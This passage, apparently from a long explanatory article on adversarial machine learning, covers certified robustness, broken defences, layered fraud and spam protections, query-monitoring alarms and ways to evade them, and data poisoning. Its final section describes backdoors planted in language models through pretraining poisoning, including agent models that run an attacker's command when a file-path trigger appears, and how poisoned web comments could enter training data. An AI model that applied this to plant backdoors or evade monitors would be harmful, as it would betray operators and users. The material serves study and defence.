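Here pA is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and pB is the probability for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It gives 1.28 for pA = 0.9 and −1.28 for pB = 0.1. If σ is 0.5, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof relies on the fact that a perturbation shifts every noisy copy by the same amount. With two categories, the share of copies with the original label falls the most when the network's decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the shift. Even then, it falls only to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of the perturbation. In the example, a perturbation of length 0.3 leaves at least 75% of the copies with the original label, and that label is guaranteed a majority until the length reaches 0.64. The proof makes no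 assumptions about the network, so it applies to networks of any size or design.

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, allowing at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture on one graphics card. Classifying a picture without a certificate took only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the classifier gave no answer for 12% of pictures because the vote among so few copies was too close. An attacker could also try to stop it from answering by making the vote close.

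The table gives their ImageNet results. A picture counts as certified if the classifier labels it correctly and that label provably holds within the radius.

| Noise σ | Correct on unaltered pictures | Certified radius (L2) | Certified at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

More noise allows larger radii but makes the pictures harder to recognise. Even the larger radii are small in practice. Changing every value in a 224-by-224 colour picture by a single brightness step of 1/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.5. Nobody would notice that change, but a certificate with a radius of 0.64 does not cover it. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) also describes certified radii as typically smaller than imperceptible perturbations.

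### Proofs about the network itself

Formal verification proves properties of a network's own output with certainty, whereas randomized smoothing certifies, with high probability, a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. For a linear classifier, verification only requires computing the L2 distance from the input to the decision boundary, which is the gap between the input's score and the threshold divided by the length of the weight vector.

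An exact verifier uses methods from logic or optimisation to find a permitted perturbation that changes a neural network's label, or to prove that none exists. Many networks are built from units that are either on or off. Each unit that a perturbation could switch may double the number of cases to check, so 50 such units can produce about 10¹⁵ cases. Verifiers can rule out many cases at once, but when Cohen and colleagues reviewed exact methods in 2019, none had handled a network with more than about 100,000 units. Developers also had to train networks of that size in a way that limited what the networks could learn.

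Conservative verifiers are faster because they track only the range of values each unit could take. Suppose a pixel value lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two units copy it, and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always 0, but a verifier that keeps only the ranges computes a range of −0.2 to 0.2. This excess width builds up from layer to layer until the verifier can no longer rule out a wrong label, even if no perturbation could cause one. Developers can train a network to keep the ranges narrow, but this restricts its design. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, still consider the time and memory requirements infeasible for complex networks or high-dimensional data.

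### Defences that only looked strong

Most proposed defences use neither certification nor adversarial training, and many have failed as soon as somebody designed an attack for them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The defences were all said to withstand white-box attacks, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which gave an attacker no useful direction even though adversarial examples still existed. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training, and the attacks did not disprove the claims that Mądry and colleagues had made for theirs.

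Some of the defences cleaned up the picture before classifying it, using a step that had no usable gradient. Because the cleaned picture is close to the original, the attacker can run this step normally but ignore it when calculating the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but good enough for an attack that runs over many iterations. The rounding step in the phishing detectors that Roh and colleagues attacked also had no usable gradient. Other defences made random changes to the picture. Against these, the attacker averages the gradient over many random changes, as with a printed object that has to fool a classifier from several angles.

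Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs. If a one-step attack does better than one with many steps, or a black-box attack does better than a white-box one, the attack that should be stronger is probably stuck. An attack with no limit on the size of the change is also probably stuck if it fails on some images, since an unlimited attacker could replace the whole picture.

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with results for adaptive attacks, which attackers design with knowledge of the defence, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report these figures in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, where they still broke thirteen recent defences. They chose the thirteen to cover a variety of ideas, so the result is not a failure rate for defences in general, but they did not leave out any that withstood their attacks.

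The new attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers. Some of the original attacks had been designed for an earlier defence. Others optimised a quantity that did not correspond to a successful attack, so they could have missed adversarial examples even if they had found its maximum. Many combinations of a weak defence with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training could not reliably find adversarial examples.

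### Why detection is not a shortcut

Detecting altered inputs has proved difficult, though it seems easier than classifying them correctly. A classifier that refuses suspicious inputs would often be good enough, but Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021), Tramèr gave a general reason for such failures.

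Tramèr showed how to build a classifier from a detector that either labels an input or rejects it. If the detector never gives a wrong label for any change up to a distance ε, the classifier gives the right label for any change up to ε/2. When the detector accepts the input, the classifier uses its label. Otherwise, the classifier searches within ε/2 of the input for another input that the detector accepts, and uses that label.

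The search always succeeds, because the original, unaltered input lies within ε/2 of the altered one and the detector accepts it. The resulting label is also correct, because any input the search finds is within ε/2 of the altered input and therefore within ε of the original, where the detector never gives a wrong label. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

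The search would take far too long with a real network, which is why the title includes "nearly". Tramèr's proof is mainly useful for checking published claims. A detector that is right 90% of the time against changes of 8/255 implies a classifier that is right 90% of the time against changes of 4/255, and the best classifier at the time reached about 79% without extra training data. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied a classifier far better than any known, though none of the papers claimed such a breakthrough. An impossibly slow classifier might be that good, but Tramèr argues that nobody yet knows how to turn extra computation during classification into robustness, and that the limit seems to be a lack of data, which the construction does not address.

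The theorem applies to a detector whose attacker can change the input only by a limited amount. Liveness detection instead has to reject a perfect picture of the right person, and it can use evidence such as depth or a response to a prompt.

### Whether testing has improved

Evaluations of defences against small changes to images have become more reliable. *RobustBench* reports that AutoAttack lowered the measured robustness of almost all the defences its developers retested. The RobustBench leaderboard restricts defences that are hard to test, such as those that use randomness. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts more than 50 published defences that adaptive attacks had bypassed, and credits shared leaderboards with making evaluations reliable and comparable.

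A fixed set of attacks has limits, however. Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each has to fit its defence. RobustBench's maintainers reply that AutoAttack is accurate for most of the networks they accept, and they invite adaptive attacks on any result that looks too good. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) supports Tramèr's view. It reports that adding a small network in front of a classifier masked the gradient well enough to resist AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks. Black-box attacks could still succeed, but choosing at random among several such classifiers defeated those too. RobustBench's restriction on randomness addresses the random selection, but a company testing its own product may not apply the same rule.

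Attacks also need better tests. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) finds that comparisons of attacks are often methodologically flawed, and a weak or faulty attack makes any defence look strong. It proposes AttackBench, a standard test that ranks implementations of attacks by how well they expose a network's worst case. *Auto-ART* (2026) retested ten networks from RobustBench, measuring the size of input changes in three ways, and argues that a single measure hides worst-case failures. Athalye and colleagues similarly warned in 2018 that training only against attacks that limit the change to each pixel provides little protection against attacks whose limit is measured differently.

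Progress has been slow even with better measurement. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) calls resistance to small perturbations a "toy" problem that has still seen slow progress, and partly blames evaluations that were not rigorous. It considers the situation worse for language models, where researchers do not even agree on what counts as a successful attack. The leaderboard fits the claim about small perturbations, since the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by about 30 points in the seven years to 2024 and has not risen since.

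### What a distance limit leaves out

The attackers in the earlier sections rarely keep their changes small. A grey bar over 1% of a 224-by-224 picture alters about 1,500 values. If each changes by 0.5, the L2 distance is about 19, or 30 times the radius in the worked example, and each change is 16 times the RobustBench limit of 8/255. A phisher's blurred logo or a pair of printed glasses can easily change a picture that much. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates based on pixel distance are unlikely to cover rotating or shifting a picture, which changes many values in ways a person would hardly notice.

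Certificates can also use other measures of distance, and Cullen and colleagues mention some for text-like data that count insertions, deletions and substitutions. A certificate of this kind could guarantee that adding two words will not get a spam message past a filter, but a spammer can add 200, which the guarantee would not cover. No one has a formula for the spammer's real limit, which is that the message must still sell something.

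Masks and cloned voices are harder to certify against, because there may be no original input from which to measure the change. If the verifier accepts a clone with a high score, a certificate around that clone would prove only that the verifier also accepts slightly different versions of it.

Cullen and colleagues point out that certificates in general give the distance to the nearest input with a different label, but do not show that the current label is right or that nobody has altered the input. A classifier that gave every input the same label would have a certificate for all of them. In published tests, researchers know the correct labels and count only correct answers as certified, but an operator does not have those labels. An attacker who can see the certificates can also use them to locate adversarial examples, so Cullen and colleagues advise showing them only to trusted users.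 They worry most that operators will neglect other protections because of the word "guarantee", and call the likely result "security theater".

They also consider the reply that a partial improvement is still an improvement, and agree. A stronger reply is that worst-case tests are useful even when attackers behave differently. If a faint change can flip a classifier's answer, the answer depends on something an attacker can easily alter, and the operator has learned this without waiting for a real attack. Roh and colleagues exposed weak phishing detectors with such a test. Passing is only a minimum requirement, and the operator still has to test the classifier with blurred logos, masks or cloned voices, depending on what it is supposed to stop.

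## Protections around the classifier

The robustness tests in the previous section gave the attacker direct access to the classifier. In most services the classifier is one part of a larger system, which may also check who submitted an input, which device sent it and how many inputs came before it. These checks don't make the classifier itself harder to fool, but they can make each attempt slower, more expensive or more likely to get the attacker caught.

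### Facebook's four layers

Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook deals with a spammer who tries to post a pornographic picture with a link. The post has to get past four layers, the last of which contains the content classifiers. Most research on evading spam filters instead assumes a single classifier that examines the content and shows the sender its decision.

| Layer | What it checks | What it is meant to stop |
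|---|---|---|
| Automation | Whether a program is performing the action | Scripts, bots, software that imitates a phone |
| Access | Whether the account obtained its permission to post legitimately | Fake or hijacked accounts, stolen access tokens |
| Activity | How fast the account acts, what mix of actions it takes and how it interacts with other users | Spam, fake engagement, bulk copying of data |
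| Application | What the content shows or says | Nudity, hate speech, gun sales |

The automation, access and activity layers respond to how a spammer behaves, so changing a picture's pixels has no effect on them. If these layers work well, most of what reaches the application layer is small-scale rule-breaking by real people. The deep-learning models that researchers usually attack are most useful at the application layer.

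A blocked spammer typically can't tell which layer was responsible. Suppose the spammer alters the picture and Facebook removes the post anyway. The alteration may have failed, or it may have gotten past the nudity detector and the post was removed because the account was posting too fast. Each layer can contain several models and hand-written rules, and the layers also share information. If the fake-account detector finds signs that an account is fake, but not enough to block it, Facebook may reduce how many actions the account can take. A separate component then chooses the response, which may be a ban, a deleted post, a puzzle to prove that the user is human, or no action for the time being. The same post can therefore get different responses on different days.

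Facebook's layers of protection are a serious obstacle to black-box attacks, which depend on learning whether each small change helped. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer needed thousands of test messages and a reliable answer to each one. Facebook's automation layer is designed to stop such a rapid series of queries, and the answers would be unreliable. The spammer can slow down, buy more accounts or pay people to post by hand, but each takes time or money. It is harder to judge how much protection the layers add, because the case study comes from inside the company and gives no figures for what each layer stops.

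### Limits and alarms on queries

The simplest protection against repeated querying is to limit how many queries each account can make. If an attack needs 5,000 queries and the service allows 100 a day, the attacker needs one account for 50 days or 50 accounts for one day. A limit works best when accounts are hard to get, so it depends on something like Facebook's access layer.

An operator can also look for sequences of queries that ordinary users would not send. A black-box search submits many versions of one input, each slightly different from the last. Monitoring software can detect this pattern without classifying any single input as adversarial. It can reduce each query to a short code that is the same for similar inputs, store the recent codes and raise an alarm when a new one matches.

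Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, tested three such alarms on a classifier of small CIFAR-10 pictures. Each alarm compared a new query with the previous 50. Without an alarm, Square Attack, which changes square blocks of pixels, succeeded in all 100 trials. It took 63 queries on average against an ordinary network and 72 against one with adversarial training. The table gives the number of trials in which the attack succeeded before the alarm went off:

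| What the alarm compares | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Largest difference in any pixel value | 34 | 24 |
| Codes from a standard similarity hash | 17 | 8 |
| Codes from Blacklight, a published detector | 24 | 13 |

Adversarial training and monitoring seem to help each other, since a network that takes longer to fool gives the monitor more chances to detect the attack. Eykholt and colleagues also ran projected gradient descent against the monitored networks and detected it most of the time. That result matters less because an attacker who has the weights can run the search on a private copy and submit only the finished image.

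Attackers can hide a search by sending unrelated pictures between its steps until the earlier versions are no longer in the alarm's memory. With 35 filler rounds between attack rounds, Square Attack succeeded in only 23 of 100 trials against Blacklight and the adversarially trained network. Eykholt and colleagues write that success rose to almost 100% with more than 35. This method requires extra queries. For example, an attack of 15 rounds with 50 filler pictures in each of the 14 gaps needs 700 fillers. The attacker also has to guess how far back the alarm's memory goes, and guessing too low triggers the alarm.

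Attackers can also send each query from a different account, which defeats an alarm that examines accounts one at a time. The operator can compare queries across all users instead, at the risk of more false alarms. Eykholt and colleagues found no false alarms when they ran Blacklight on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, 117,577 photographs of landmarks and 4,890 voice commands. But a live service would probably have some, because real users send the same photo twice, forward attachments and retry failed selfies.

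Blocked queries are riskier for an attacker than accepted ones. A malware writer attracts no attention by submitting a file that the detector passes, but a blocked file may lead to a ban or an investigation. Eykholt and colleagues cite newer attacks that reduce the number of blocked queries to a few hundred, which they consider still plenty to alert a defender. They offer no solution to an attacker who sends only ordinary inputs, trains a surrogate model on the classifier's answers and searches offline for an input that evades detection.

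### Hidden scores, human review and retraining

An operator can make it harder to search for evasive inputs or copy the model by returning only a label, without the score. Proofpoint, an email security company, exposed its model's outputs in the headers of the emails it scanned. According to Eykholt and colleagues, researchers sent many emails through the service, collected the outputs, trained a surrogate model on them and used it to design emails to get past the real filter.

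Hiding the scores would have made this attack slower but not impossible. Researchers at Kaspersky built a working surrogate of their own company's malware detector using only its yes-or-no answers. Some systems don't give outsiders even a label. The phishing detector whose logs Apruzzese and colleagues searched is one of them. To test a page against it, a phisher would have to subscribe to the company's product, open the page and wait to see whether it was added to a blocklist.

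Identity checks can withhold information too. NIST requires services to keep rejected applicants from working out which of the details they entered matched official records. Otherwise a thief whose stolen data was partly wrong could correct it one attempt at a time. But an honest applicant who mistyped an address may not find out what went wrong either.

Human reviewers can judge cases that are difficult for the classifier. The phishing detector sent its analysts about 300 uncertain pages a day, and the company used these cases to improve the detector. This is an efficient way to choose training examples because the analysts spend their time where the classifier is weakest. If many phishers start blurring logos, the detector will send their pages to analysts, who will label them for training, and the trick should gradually stop working.

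A phisher can switch to a new trick before the operator deploys the retrained detector. A better-informed attacker can aim for a confident wrong answer, so that the page never reaches an analyst. The operator could find some of these pages by also sending analysts a random sample of confident decisions. Attackers can also overwhelm the analysts with borderline cases, or poison the next version by submitting inputs they want it to learn from. The Gmail experiment suggested that retraining does little against an attack computed on several surrogates at once.

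### Evidence from the device

Since an injected recording of the real person may contain no sign of fraud, a remote identity check also needs evidence of where the video came from. The service can start by checking for a virtual camera, an emulator or a jailbroken phone (one with the manufacturer's restrictions removed). But these checks run on the attacker's own device, so the attacker may be able to change what they report.

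Device attestation moves part of the check into hardware. The service sends the phone a random number. A protected chip in the phone signs a statement that contains this number and describes the state of the phone's software. The signing key never leaves the chip. The service verifies the signature against the manufacturer's records. An attacker can't reuse an old statement, because it would contain the wrong number, and can't easily forge a new one without the key.

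Attestation provides evidence that the phone is untampered, but not that a real face is in front of it. An attacker can still point an untampered phone at a screen showing the victim's face. This is a presentation attack rather than an injection attack, so liveness detection can look for moiré bands and missing depth.

Ideally, the camera would sign the pictures it takes. Experts at a July 2026 event of the European Association for Biometrics considered this technically possible but unlikely to become mandatory soon, according to Biometric Update. Many webcams and built-in cameras lack this protection, so a service that required it would turn away their owners.

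### Challenges and confirmation codes

An unpredictable challenge helps show that the person in the video is responding live. If a service picks three different actions out of ten and asks for them in random order, there are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possible sequences, so a recording of one sequence prepared in advance has a 1 in 720 chance of matching. A live face swap can follow any sequence, so the challenge helps against swaps mainly by causing visible errors. NIST suggests asking people to move an object between the camera and their face, but in a small study by Firc and colleagues, this kind of action made one face-swap program harder to detect.

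Requiring a non-biometric factor forces the attacker to steal something else. For logins, NIST requires a physical device alongside biometrics. When somebody opens an account, the service can send a confirmation code to an address or phone number it has already linked to the claimed identity. NIST requires at least six random digits, so a single guess has at most a 1 in a million chance of being right. The code expires after 10 minutes if sent to a phone, 24 hours if sent by email and 21 days if sent by post within the contiguous United States.

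Even a perfect deepfake does not let an attacker read a code sent to the victim by post. The attacker can instead persuade a phone company to move the victim's number to another SIM card, which will then receive codes sent to that number, or trick the victim into reading the code aloud. NIST therefore recommends checking whether a number has recently moved. It also requires services to notify the person at a validated address after an identity check succeeds, so that a victim can report the fraud.

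Some checks work across accounts. For example, searching for each new applicant's face among earlier applicants could have exposed the New Jersey unemployment fraud. NIST allows such searches but does not require them. A service that uses one must manually review a match before rejecting the applicant, since the match might be the applicant's twin.

### What the standards require in late 2026

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4) replaced the previous edition in July 2025. The changes NIST lists include new controls against injection attacks and forged media. In the supporting text in *Threats and Security Considerations*, NIST recommends combining active and passive liveness detection with checks on the sensor, the connection and the submitted files.

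The binding rules are less demanding than that list. Every remote identity check that uses biometrics, document images or video must include a technical measure, such as virtual camera detection, to increase confidence that a genuine sensor produced the media. The service must also use protected connections and analyse all submitted media for signs of forgery. If a staff member conducts the check by live video, it must include random cues. Device attestation and sensor authentication are only recommended. Face matching is optional at the lowest of NIST's assurance levels, according to NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements*.

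NIST's 7% limit applies to presentation attacks and has no equivalent for injection attacks. A service must measure how often its media analysis misses forgeries and share the results on request with the agencies that rely on the service. According to the guidelines, liveness detection and live capture of documents cannot stop every injection attack.

CEN approved its specification on injection attacks, CEN/TS 18099, for provisional use in October 2024, initially for three years. From late 2026, CEN will ask its members whether to convert it into a full European Standard. The specification explains how to plan a test of an injection attack detection system, including whether the system accepts legitimate users. It excludes presentation attacks, which ISO/IEC 30107 covers, and the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms such as secure elements. Device attestation relies on such hardware, so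 a product can pass without anyone having tested that part of it.

Laboratories and vendors already use the specification. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) reports that the testing company iBeta began offering evaluations against it in June. Liang (2026) reports in *ShareID secures high-level certification across PAD and IAD standards* that in September the identity company ShareID obtained certification covering the specification.

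The international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection*, builds on CEN's document and has almost the same scope. In mid-2026 it was still a working draft, at the stage it had reached in June 2025. According to iBeta's announcement, publication is planned for 2027. Biometric Update reported in July that the standard is likely to score attacks by complexity. ISO's related project on testing deepfake detectors, *Information technology — Biometric deepfake attack detection — Testing and reporting*, is at an earlier stage.

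Rules from ETSI, a European standards body, already require some European companies to run documented tests of their injection attack detection. *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS* (Singal, 2026) reports a deadline at the end of 2026 for qualified trust service providers, companies the EU authorises to supply services such as legally recognised electronic signatures. The tests cover presentation attacks, injection attacks and the matcher.

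### Whether the layers add up

Eykholt and colleagues argue that research on evasion unduly favours attackers. They counted 21 papers on evasion attacks and 4 on defences at two major security conferences in 2023. Attack papers commonly assume unlimited access to the model, while a proposed defence has to withstand every future attack on the model alone. All 31 evasion defences in a widely used IBM toolkit either change the model or filter its inputs.

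Eykholt and colleagues' main example is a published attack on software that looks for improper access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who has full access to the detection model and knows all or part of the access log. They estimate that even an attacker with part of the log would have to know about nearly 25,000 record accesses in a week, whereas a doctor sees about 140 patients in that time. The attacker would need help from the hospital's IT staff, who could bypass the detector altogether.

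The criticism is persuasive for systems like this one, but attackers can sometimes get the model, as with Chrome's phishing classifier and Gmail's file classifier. Eykholt and colleagues themselves describe a misconfigured server at Clearview AI, a face recognition company, that exposed source code and credentials an attacker could have used to download model information. They also accept that once an attacker has a finished adversarial input, only a robust model will help. An operator can still test the model alone to learn what happens when the outer layers fail.

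The case for layers also depends on their failing separately. For two layers A and B, the chance that an attack gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

Suppose two layers, A and B, each miss 10% of attacks, and an attack must get past both. If their errors are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of attacks get through, or 10 in 1,000. If B misses every attack that A misses, 100 in 1,000 get through, as many as with one layer. If B misses half of the attacks that A misses, 50 in 1,000 get through.

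A fraud against China's tax system that began in 2018 shows how two checks can fail together. According to Eykholt and colleagues, two people used a deepfake app to turn high-definition photographs into lifelike videos, then used a modified phone to bypass the camera and submit them. The matcher and liveness detection received the same false video, so one bypass defeated both. The seven detectors in the phishing contest also failed together, against four different teams. Adding an eighth detector that reads the same HTML would probably have helped less than limiting submissions.

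Attackers choose their inputs, so an average miss rate can be misleading. Someone who finds one kind of video that passes both checks will keep using it. Each added layer also wrongly rejects some honest users. Two layers that each reject 2% of them will together reject almost 4% if the errors are independent. Before adding a second layer, an operator can run the same set of attacks against both layers and count how many get past both.

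## How evasion differs from poisoning

The protections in the previous section assume that the classifier is sound and that the attacker has to get a misleading input past it. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data, or with the model during training. The finished classifier then gives wrong answers, sometimes to inputs that nobody has altered.

### Two ways to score −0.1

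The spammer who evaded the toy filter lowered a message's score from 2.5 to −0.1 by adding "meeting" and "agenda". A poisoner can reach the same score by lowering the weights of "free" and "winner" from 2.0 and 1.5, leaving the starting score of −1 unchanged.

Suppose the filter learned from 10,000 spam messages and 10,000 legitimate ones. "Free" appeared in 739 of the spam messages and "winner" in 448, and each appeared in 100 of the legitimate ones. The spammer now gets 365 spam messages into the training data with the label "legitimate", perhaps by marking them "not spam" from accounts the spammer controls. All 365 contain "free", and 211 also contain "winner". When the operator next retrains the filter, the weight of "free" becomes

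ln[(739/10,000) / (465/10,365)] ≈ 0.5

and the weight of "winner" falls to about 0.4. The original message scores 0.5 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.1 and gets through unaltered. So does every later message like it, including those from other spammers. The mislabelled messages make up only 1.8% of the training data, but the spammer needed a way to get them in and had to wait for the retraining.

| | Evasion | Poisoning without a trigger | Backdoor |
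|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Deployment | Training | Training, then deployment |
| Access needed | Control over one's own input | A way into the training data or the training process | The same, and usually control over an input |
| What the attacker changes | An input | The weights, through the data or directly | The weights, and later an input |
| Who is affected | Whoever relies on that decision | Everyone whose inputs the attack affects | Whoever relies on decisions about inputs with the trigger |
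| How long it lasts | One decision, though the trick may work again | Until the operator repairs or replaces the model | The same, often unnoticed |
| Evidence left | The altered input | The poisoned samples, and sometimes lower accuracy | The poisoned samples and any input with the trigger |

After an evasion, an operator who kept the input can run it through the same classifier again and reproduce the error. A poisoned classifier may fail on an ordinary input, and the cause may lie in data collected months earlier. Vassilev and colleagues describe poison forensics, which traces a wrong decision back to the training samples responsible. This works only if the operator has kept the training data.

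### Poisoning as a two-level problem

An evasion attack minimises the score g(x′) over possible inputs x′ while the weights w stay fixed. A poisoner instead chooses a set of training samples P and has to predict which weights the training will produce. Biggio and Roli write this as one optimisation problem inside another:

maximise L(V, w\*) over P

where w\* minimises L(T ∪ P, w) over w

T is the clean training data, L is the loss, and V is a set of untouched samples that the attacker wants the classifier to get wrong. The second line is the operator's ordinary training, and P affects the attacker's goal only through the resulting weights w\*. In this version, the attacker tries to cause as many errors as possible. A spammer who wants particular messages delivered would instead put those messages in V with the label "legitimate" and minimise the loss.

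Adversarial training nests the two problems the other way round.

Testing one candidate for P means retraining the classifier. Attackers can avoid this for simple models, because at the end of training the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is zero. If a poisoned sample p changes slightly, the weights must change just enough to keep that gradient at zero:

change in w\* = −H⁻¹ · B · (change in p)

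H contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and B describes how the gradient changes with p. H has 16 entries for the toy filter's four weights and a trillion for a network with a million weights. Biggio and Roli call this method impractical for deep networks and describe an alternative that runs the training steps in reverse to obtain the gradient. Their own example is a simple classifier trained on only 200 handwritten digits.

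Simpler attacks need no such calculation. The spammer with 365 mislabelled messages used label flipping, which only requires giving samples the wrong label. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning research, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) found that most black-box poisoning attacks rely on surrogate models. This is unsurprising because a poisoner can't learn anything about the samples by querying the target until the operator has retrained it.

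### Making a filter block real mail

Cinà and colleagues distinguish three types of poisoning. Indiscriminate attacks cause as many errors as possible, targeted attacks cause errors on chosen inputs, and backdoor attacks cause errors on inputs that contain a trigger.

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues used indiscriminate poisoning to make the SpamBayes filter block legitimate mail. The attacker sends emails containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. The victim correctly labels them as spam and retrains the filter, which then treats those words as signs of spam. If enough real messages end up in the spam folder, the victim has to search through it or switch the filter off, and either way sees the spam.

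SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1, based on how common the word is in spam and in legitimate mail. Suppose the training set has 5,000 messages of each kind, and a customer's surname appears in 10 spam messages and 40 legitimate ones. Before smoothing, its score is 10/(10 + 40) = 0.2. After 101 attack emails containing the surname, the score is

(111/5,101) / (111/5,101 + 40/5,000) ≈ 0.73

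A common word that appears in 250 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones also starts at 0.2, but rises only to 0.26. The attack therefore does the most damage to rare words, such as the names and technical terms that Graham had expected to protect legitimate mail.

SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate messages when attack emails made up 1% of its training set of 10,000 messages. The attack emails were very long. At 2% of messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the genuine mail combined, so a limit on message length would have made the attack much harder. Vassilev and colleagues class the attack as white-box, but its basic version requires little more than knowing the language of the victim's mail.

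Nelson and colleagues also tested a targeted attack, which a company might use to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's bid. The attacker guesses words that the bid will contain and sends spam full of them. With 300 attack emails added to an inbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of the words changed the classification of 60% of the target messages, or about 12 of the 20 tested.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that only a chosen trigger activates. In the toy filter, the trigger could be the invented word "zxqv". The attacker adds 50 harmless messages containing it to the training data, labelled as legitimate mail. If the filter adds one to every count to avoid dividing by zero, the weight of "zxqv" is about ln(1/51) ≈ −3.9. A message with "free", "winner" and "zxqv" then scores 2.5 − 3.9 = −1.4 and gets through. Ordinary mail never contains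 the word, so normal tests don't reveal the backdoor.

The 50 messages were harmless, so nobody had to mislabel them. Vassilev and colleagues call this a clean-label attack and consider it more realistic than one in which the attacker controls the labels, though it typically takes more samples.

Face recognition can have backdoors too. Vassilev and colleagues cite an experiment in which ordinary sunglasses and earrings triggered backdoors in poisoned systems. The printed eyeglass frames described earlier needed a pattern computed to exploit a network that nobody had tampered with. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the glasses first, and training makes the network respond to them.

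According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both training data and test data, because the attacker has to plant the association and later present the trigger. This is usually true, but *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) describes an exception in which the triggers are file paths containing a company's name. An employee's own request could easily include such a path, so the attacker would not have to touch the input.

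An attacker can also plant a backdoor without touching the victim's data. If a company downloads a pretrained model and adapts it, or pays somebody else to do the training, the model can arrive with the backdoor already in it. Checking its accuracy on the company's own test data would not reveal the trigger.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large language model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. These models generate text rather than classify inputs, but a backdoor gets into them in the same way as it gets into a classifier.

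Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens (words or word fragments). The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 of these documents into the training data and trained every configuration three times. With 250 documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data for the largest model, which had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

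The finding is strong evidence that a larger training set does not dilute this kind of backdoor, but the behaviour it triggered was very simple. Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that switches from English to German, and one that makes a model comply with harmful requests after fine-tuning. There too, the number of poisoned samples mattered more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, but they did not test whether a backdoor from the initial training survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

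Hu and colleagues tested whether a more dangerous behaviour would survive later training on clean data. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. They gave the largest model 32 attempts at each request that contained a file path with the company's name. It issued the attacker's command at least once for 92.7% of these requests, compared with 13.1% for the smallest model.

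A rare string of characters was a much weaker trigger. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number in the 2025 study, the largest model issued the command for only 1.4% of requests containing that string, though this result comes from a single training run. The 2025 study's figure of 250 documents therefore does not necessarily apply to every backdoor or model.

Getting the documents into the training data is a separate problem. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on a web page would end up there:

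0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The number of pages an attacker would have to try depends on the share of pages with a comment section, the share of comments that survive when software extracts a page's text, and the share that survive filtering. For 250 comments to survive both steps, the attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages. Most have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,500 comments, which software could do. Graf and colleagues simulated the posting rather than carrying it out on live sites.

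Their comments averaged 37.5 words, though, while the poisoned documents in the 250-document study averaged 1,680 tokens, so the two results together don't establish that 250 short comments would plant a backdoor. Findings on model size also conflict. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor after clean training, while Graf and colleagues, who planted a preference for one company over another, found that larger models kept less of that preference. The studies differed in both the planted behaviour and the later training, and either difference could explain the conflict.

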